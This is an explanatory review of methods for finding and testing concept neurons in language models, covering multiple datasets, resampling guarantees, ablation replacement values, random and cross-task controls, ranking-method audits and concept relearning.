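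A test can only compare labels that someone has thought of. It can show that "conjunction" fits neuron 7027 better than "addition", but it can't rule out a third label that fits even better.

### Using several datasets

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing every interpretation on more than one dataset. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses two datasets, chat conversations and web pages, but pools the texts that most activate each neuron before describing the neuron's meanings. Pooling can hide a dataset whose texts activate the neuron less strongly. In the BERT study, the ranges of a unit's ten highest activations in two corpora overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one corpus. Keeping a separate top ten for each dataset prevents one from crowding out the other.

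Another response is to choose neurons by their output weights, which don't depend on the text the model reads. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, selected neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output vectors closely match a single token. They argue that these neurons are less prone to the BERT illusion because they are likely to promote the same token in any context. They also took their prompts from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. Every set of top prompts they checked came from at least two parts of the collection. They accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

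A neuron's output weights determine which token it promotes, but not which concept it should be labeled with. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 large promotes the word "number". Neo and colleagues found that one attention head activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another in phrases such as "mobile number". In a dataset of music articles, it would look like a neuron for chart positions, and in a dataset of web forms, like one for contact details. Neither has much to do with arithmetic, but a search for arithmetic neurons with "number" among its seed words could also return this neuron.

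Success on several datasets may show only that a set of neurons can detect a behaviour, not that the behaviour is located in those neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) makes this distinction when re-examining earlier work that used a small set of neurons to detect when a model makes up an answer. The neurons still detected this in two models and on three sets of questions. But an L1 penalty can drop neurons that carry the same information as the ones it keeps, so the paper recommends checking how strongly the neurons correlate, whether resampling the data changes the list, and whether a classifier that spreads its weights more widely ranks them the same way. It also calls for baselines for any intervention and tests on other datasets.

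### What resampling can guarantee

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a label's measured score can be from its true one. They assume that the test inputs are a random sample from the population of interest. If accuracy is the score, then with probability 1 − δ the error for every label on the list is at most

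r = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

where m is the number of labels and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 inputs and δ = 5%, r is 0.023. The label with the highest measured accuracy can then be at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best label on the list. For IoU, the only inputs that count are those on which the neuron fires or the label applies. If there are 500 of them, r rises to 0.10.

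They also propose a method for finding out how easily the winning label changes:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original one, putting each input back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Find the best label for the neuron on the new dataset.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, collect labels until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 wins.

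The result is a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. Under certain assumptions, Yan and colleagues can calculate a minimum probability that the set contains the right one. On the image classifier ResNet-50, they found that NetDissect's labels changed less from one draw to the next than CLIP-Dissect's, and that CLIP-Dissect tended to suggest more abstract labels, such as "fostering".

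A researcher could redraw the prompts several times, repeat the search on each draw, and count how often each neuron appears in the top-k set. If a neuron appears in nearly every draw, its selection doesn't depend on a few unusual prompts.

However, the guarantee holds only if the right label is on the list and its true score is higher than every other label's by some margin. The proof also treats the 100 draws as independent experiments, although they all come from the same original inputs. If those inputs are unrepresentative, every draw will be too.

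In an example from Yan and colleagues, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays might have a neuron that seems to respond to cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to a marking that one hospital puts on its images. If most of the patients with pneumonia came from that hospital, "cloudy lungs" would score well, and it could score highest in all 100 draws if "hospital marking" weren't on the list of candidate labels. Redrawing from the same X-rays would never reveal the mistake, but testing the neuron on X-rays from a second hospital would.

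### Starting without a label

Researchers can also find the units first and name them later. Shilov and colleagues' groups of neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder are both found this way. A researcher's idea of arithmetic then has much less influence on which units are grouped together, although the choice of texts still matters. The label later given to a group can still fit it poorly. For example, the "multiplication" group also converts kilometres to miles.

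The same goes for learned features, whose labels Oikarinen and colleagues evaluate in the same way as labels for neurons. They warn that many common scores are unreliable for units that are rarely active, as learned features often are. Suppose a feature fires on one input in a thousand, and its label covers all of those inputs and as many others. The label is twice as broad as it should be and its IoU is only 0.5, but for 99.9% of inputs it correctly predicts whether the feature fires.

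## Testing the selected neurons by changing them

To find out whether a model uses the neurons on a list, researchers change them and measure what happens to the output. Ablating the listed neurons tests whether the model needs them. Ablating all the others tests whether the listed ones are enough. Amplifying the listed neurons tests whether they can push the model towards the concept.

The first two tests can disagree. Suppose a model has two groups of neurons, each of which can add 6 and 8 on its own. Ablating either group leaves the answer intact, so neither looks necessary, but each is enough when the other is gone. If instead one group reads the numbers and the other writes the answer, ablating either prevents the correct answer, and neither is enough alone. Amplification reveals less about a neuron's normal role, because a neuron that promotes "14" could, if amplified enough, make the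 model write "14" even in a poem.

### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation requires a replacement value, and no value is neutral:

| Method | Replacement | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The neuron may never be at zero on real text |
| Mean | The neuron's average over a reference set | It preserves whatever is the same across that set |
| Noise | A randomly disturbed value | The disturbance can disrupt the whole model |
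| Resampling | The value from another prompt | The result depends on which prompts are available |
| Counterfactual | The value from a paired prompt with a different answer | It pushes the model towards a wrong answer |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds another option, a constant chosen to do the model as little harm as possible.

If a neuron's activation is between 9 and 11 on all text, zeroing it gives the later layers a residual stream unlike any they received in training. This could harm performance on many unrelated tasks, even if the neuron carries almost no information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) makes this argument about attention heads and MLP blocks. It had to keep more components to maintain good performance when it zeroed the rest of the model. Therefore, when a test finds that a list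 of neurons is not enough, the cause may be the zeroing rather than the list.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing units in the image classifiers it tested did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, so zero is not always the more damaging choice. One possible reason is that the mean can be a less typical output than zero. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 8 on the other half never outputs its mean, 4.

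*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every sum and 0 on everything else. If the reference set contains only sums, the replacement value is 5, so ablation changes nothing and the neuron looks useless. If the set contains ordinary text, the replacement is close to 0, and the model loses the signal that it is reading a sum.

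Adding noise can be worse than either method. Rai and Yao found that a small amount ruined Llama3-8B's ability to do maths. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes resampling as probably the most principled method, because every replacement value is one the model actually produces.

Han and colleagues compared three methods on the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. They ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on other tasks in the same domain. These are the average losses in accuracy, in percentage points:

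| Replacement | Language | Formal reasoning | Physical reasoning | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 19.6 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Mean | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The counterfactual losses are the largest because this method removes information about the right answer and also inserts information about a wrong one. Zeroing the neurons did more damage than setting them to their mean in two domains and less in the other two. With every method, the neurons mattered more to their own domain than to others, where the average loss was at most 3.6 points. Li and Subramani also found that zero and mean ablation give similar estimates of how much more a list of neurons matters than a random list, with a correlation of about 0.95 across five models and six tasks.

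### Random neurons and unrelated tasks

Disabling any neurons can damage a model, so researchers compare the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones from the same layers. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) did this for 5,228 grammar neurons, 1.1% of the model's total. Disabling them changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. The selected neurons clearly have a larger effect, but the category would also change often if disabling them made the model produce nonsense.

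This control can also overturn a result. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed entries of the hidden states that it had selected for syntax, and accuracy on a grammar test fell, but it fell about as much when randomly chosen entries were zeroed instead.

Using a control set with the same number of neurons in the same layers may not be enough if the selected neurons have larger activations, as Rai and Yao's did. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this for language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Its ablation sets each neuron's activation to its mean over other languages, which is a large change for the selected neurons because their activations differ so much between languages. The control therefore shifts the activations of random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations.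 This did about 1% as much damage as ablating the selected neurons.

Removing the selected neurons may hurt performance on the concept more than removing any of the random sets, even if the selected neurons have little to do with the concept. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of "keystone neurons" whose removal makes the whole model collapse, while removing random neurons from the same layers does limited damage. If a list of arithmetic neurons included a few of these, it would easily pass the comparison with random sets. Only a test on unrelated tasks would show that the damage isn't specific to arithmetic.

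Li and Subramani's results for attention heads and whole MLP blocks show how much this second control can matter. Removing the components selected for a task did far more damage than removing random ones. But it lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing the components selected for other tasks. For neurons, the gap was about 29 points.

A harder task may lose more accuracy from any kind of damage. The best protection against mistaking this for a specific effect is a double dissociation, in which changing one set of neurons affects task X but not Y, and changing another affects Y but not X. Han and colleagues found this pattern across their six models. Changing the neurons for a language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by 0.5 on the remaining domains. Changing the neurons for a formal-reasoning task lowered accuracy by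 32.0 points within that domain and by 3.0 outside it.

The length of the list affects the result too. In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within a domain was 13 times the loss outside it for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 2.6 times for the top 5%.

### An audit of ranking methods

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used ablation to test the ranking methods in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They ranked rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one output of a linear layer in an attention or MLP block. Zeroing either of a gated neuron's two input rows switches that neuron off, but the rankings also include many rows that don't belong to neurons.

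They compared seven rankings in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Two are attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the output backwards through the layers. A third averages the ranks from those two. The other four are based on the size of the weights, the average activation, the weights multiplied by the size of their inputs (Wanda), and random order.

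The researchers zeroed the lowest-ranked or highest-ranked rows and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is 1 for perfect predictions, and a model that guessed uniformly among Llama 3's tokens would score about 128,000. Llama-3.2-1B normally scores 16.5:

| Ranking | Lowest 5% zeroed | Lowest 30% zeroed | Highest 5% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 993 | 548,000 | 15,100 |
| Weight size | 13,100 | 364,000 | 52,100 |
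| Wanda | 844 | 359,000 | 8,300 |
| Average activation | 430 | 93,800 | 298,000 |
| LRP | 21 | 288 | 387,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 25 | 603 | 260,000 |
| LRP and integrated gradients | 22 | 149 | 303,000 |

After the lowest 30% of rows were removed, perplexity was generally two to four orders of magnitude lower with the attribution methods than with the others, across all five models. The attribution methods are much better at finding rows that the model does not need.

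A search for concept neurons, however, keeps the highest-ranked ones. In the last column, the rows with the highest average activation did about as much damage as the rows chosen by the attribution methods. All four of those scores are worse than uniform guessing, so we can't tell from them which method best finds the most important rows. The test also used general text, so it measures importance to the model's predictions overall, not to any concept.

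In the table's random row, the first and last columns both come from zeroing an arbitrary 5% of the rows, averaged over three draws, yet one perplexity is 15 times the other. A control that uses only a few random sets may give a poor estimate of the effect of zeroing rows at random.

Eswar and colleagues also checked how much each ranking changed with the amount of data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation ranking from eight texts was almost identical to the one from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. The LRP ranking was less stable, at 0.913, but far better at finding dispensable rows, so stability alone doesn't show that a ranking is good.

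### When two good lists barely overlap

When each list covered 30% of the rows, the three attribution rankings had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.63 to 0.68, although one of them combines the other two. Short lists for a specific behaviour overlapped far less. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a model more likely to decline harmful requests. The top 1% from LRP and the top 1% from integrated gradients had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.03 to 0.06, so they shared about 6–11% of their rows, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

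Zeroing either method's rows nevertheless had the intended effect. Llama-3.1-8B declined 93% of requests about crime with LRP's rows zeroed, compared with 26% with random rows from the same layers zeroed. Eswar and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is redundant, so many different sets of rows are "sufficient", meaning that removing a set is enough to change the behaviour, not that the set could produce it alone. They don't claim that any one set is necessary.

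Two lists of neurons with the same effect could also be different parts of one mechanism. Removing any of several gears will stop a clock, for example, even though the gears are not spare copies of one another.

Li and Subramani's neurons may be an example. Their two attribution methods produced very different lists for the same task. But in Gemma 2 2B, removing either list reduced the model's accuracy by over half of its original value, on top of the loss from removing random neurons. If the lists were redundant, removing one should have done little harm. The lists share roughly a quarter of their neurons, though, and those might account for both losses. A researcher could test this by removing only the neurons unique to each list, first separately and then together.

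On either explanation, the phrase "the neurons of a concept" is misleading because it suggests there is one correct list. "A set of neurons whose removal impairs addition" is more accurate and leaves open how many other such sets exist.

### Shifting a probe and shifting the output

*Psychological Concept Neurons* tested whether amplifying neurons changes a model's output or only what a classifier predicts from the model's internal state. Llama-3-8B-Instruct read 60 questionnaire statements and named the personality trait each one measures, such as extraversion or agreeableness. To change the answer from one trait to another, the researchers set the top 30% of neurons for the new trait close to their highest normal activations and the top 30% for the old trait close to their lowest.

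After an intervention in layer 16, the prediction of a probe reading that layer switched to the intended trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The same intervention had almost no effect on the model's own answers. Intervening across all layers changed the answers to the intended trait only about 50% of the time for the best trait, and attempts to produce other traits often produced "extraversion".

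The high success rate with the probe is weak evidence that the model uses the selected neurons. The researchers chose these neurons because their activations separate the same 60 statements by trait that the probe was trained to separate. Pushing those activations to extremes was therefore likely to change the probe's output whether or not the model uses them. The study also has no comparison with random neurons, which matters when an intervention changes so much of the model.

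The experiment shows that control over a probe's predictions is poor evidence of control over the model's answers. The model's output was a single word from a list of five, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neurons affect the personality expressed in longer text.

### Concepts that come back

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied what happens if a model continues training after losing its concept neurons. They trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to recognise names of people, places and organisations, then ranked its units for place names by difference of means and permanently removed the top half. These units are entries of layer outputs, not hidden units of MLP blocks.

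| Stage | F1 score for recognising names |
|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 |
| After removal | 0.034 |
| After two more passes through the training data | 0.915 |
| After eight | 0.928 |

The last layer had the largest share of units for place names before the removal, but layer 4 of 6 had the largest share after retraining. Many of the units that replaced the removed ones had previously responded to something similar. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

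Recovery is not surprising, since the retraining used the same labelled names as the original training. It shows that other units can learn the task, but not that they were already performing it. Still, further training can make a list of concept neurons out of date, as Wilam found for Python. Models can also compensate for damage without any training, as *The Hydra Effect* describes.

In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name units lowered F1 less (from 0.434 to 0.385) than removing the same number of random units (from 0.443 to 0.219). This random control casts doubt on Lo and colleagues' interpretation of the first drop as confirmation that they had removed important features from that model.

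### A test that separates the label from its rivals

Suppose a list of arithmetic neurons passes every test so far. Ablating them ruins the model's sums, ablating random neurons does little, and the model still writes good poems. These results show that the neurons matter for those sums, but not that "arithmetic" describes them, because neurons that detect digits, or that make numbers more likely as answers, would give the same results.

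The missing step is to ablate the neurons and then measure tasks on which the possible labels make different predictions:

| Task | Correct next word or number | Arithmetic | Reading digits | Number answers | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6+8=" | 14 | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| "Six plus eight is" | fourteen | Worse | Same | Worse | Worse |
| "Six months after August is" | February | Worse | Same | Same | Same |
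| "The party is on 14 May. Its date is May" | 14 | Same | Worse | Worse | Same |
| A list with items numbered 11, 12 and 13 | 14 | Unclear | Worse | Worse | Same |
| "We had fish" | and | Same | Same | Same | Worse |

If "conjunction" is the right label, changing the neuron should worsen performance on the first two tasks, because a neuron for joining things might help the model interpret "+" and "plus". The prediction for the numbered list is unclear because counting from 13 to 14 could be seen as adding one. The researcher should decide what to predict in such cases before looking at the results, since either outcome could otherwise seem to support the label.

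The experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose the neurons on one set of prompts, and write new ones for the six tasks.
2. Adjust the tasks until the model is about equally accurate on all of them, so that a bigger loss doesn't just reflect a harder task.
3. Replace each listed neuron's activation with its mean over all six tasks combined. A separate mean for each task would preserve any signal that the text is a sum.
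4. Repeat this with many random sets, matched for layer and for how far the ablation moves the activations.
5. For each task, subtract the average loss with the random sets from the loss with the list.

Call the result for task t its excess loss, D_t. A label's score is then

S = average D_t where the label predicts "worse" − average D_t where it predicts "same"

Suppose the excess losses, in the order of the table, are 60, 8, 5, 55, 50 and 3 percentage points. Without the unclear task, "arithmetic" scores 24 − 29 = −5. "Reading digits" scores 55 − 5 = 50, so it is the better name, even though ablating the neurons made the model much worse at sums.

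The test can still mislead if the list mixes neurons with different functions. If half of them detect digits and the other half add, most of the number tasks will get worse, and no single label will fit well. The researcher would then have to split the list, for instance by which neurons are active on the month questions, and ablate each part separately. A small loss in performance is also ambiguous, because other neurons may have compensated.

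Existing studies cover only parts of this design. Naganna and colleagues tested their neurons only on arithmetic, written as symbols, code and word problems. Han and colleagues come closest, because they tested every pair of 46 tasks. Their tasks include sums written in words, which contain no digits, and sorting numbers, which requires reading digits but no addition. However, they report the losses by domain, and the "formal reasoning" domain combines arithmetic with logic and code. A breakdown by task would show whether neurons for sums also matter for sorting. Someone would still need to add the copied dates and the conjunctions.
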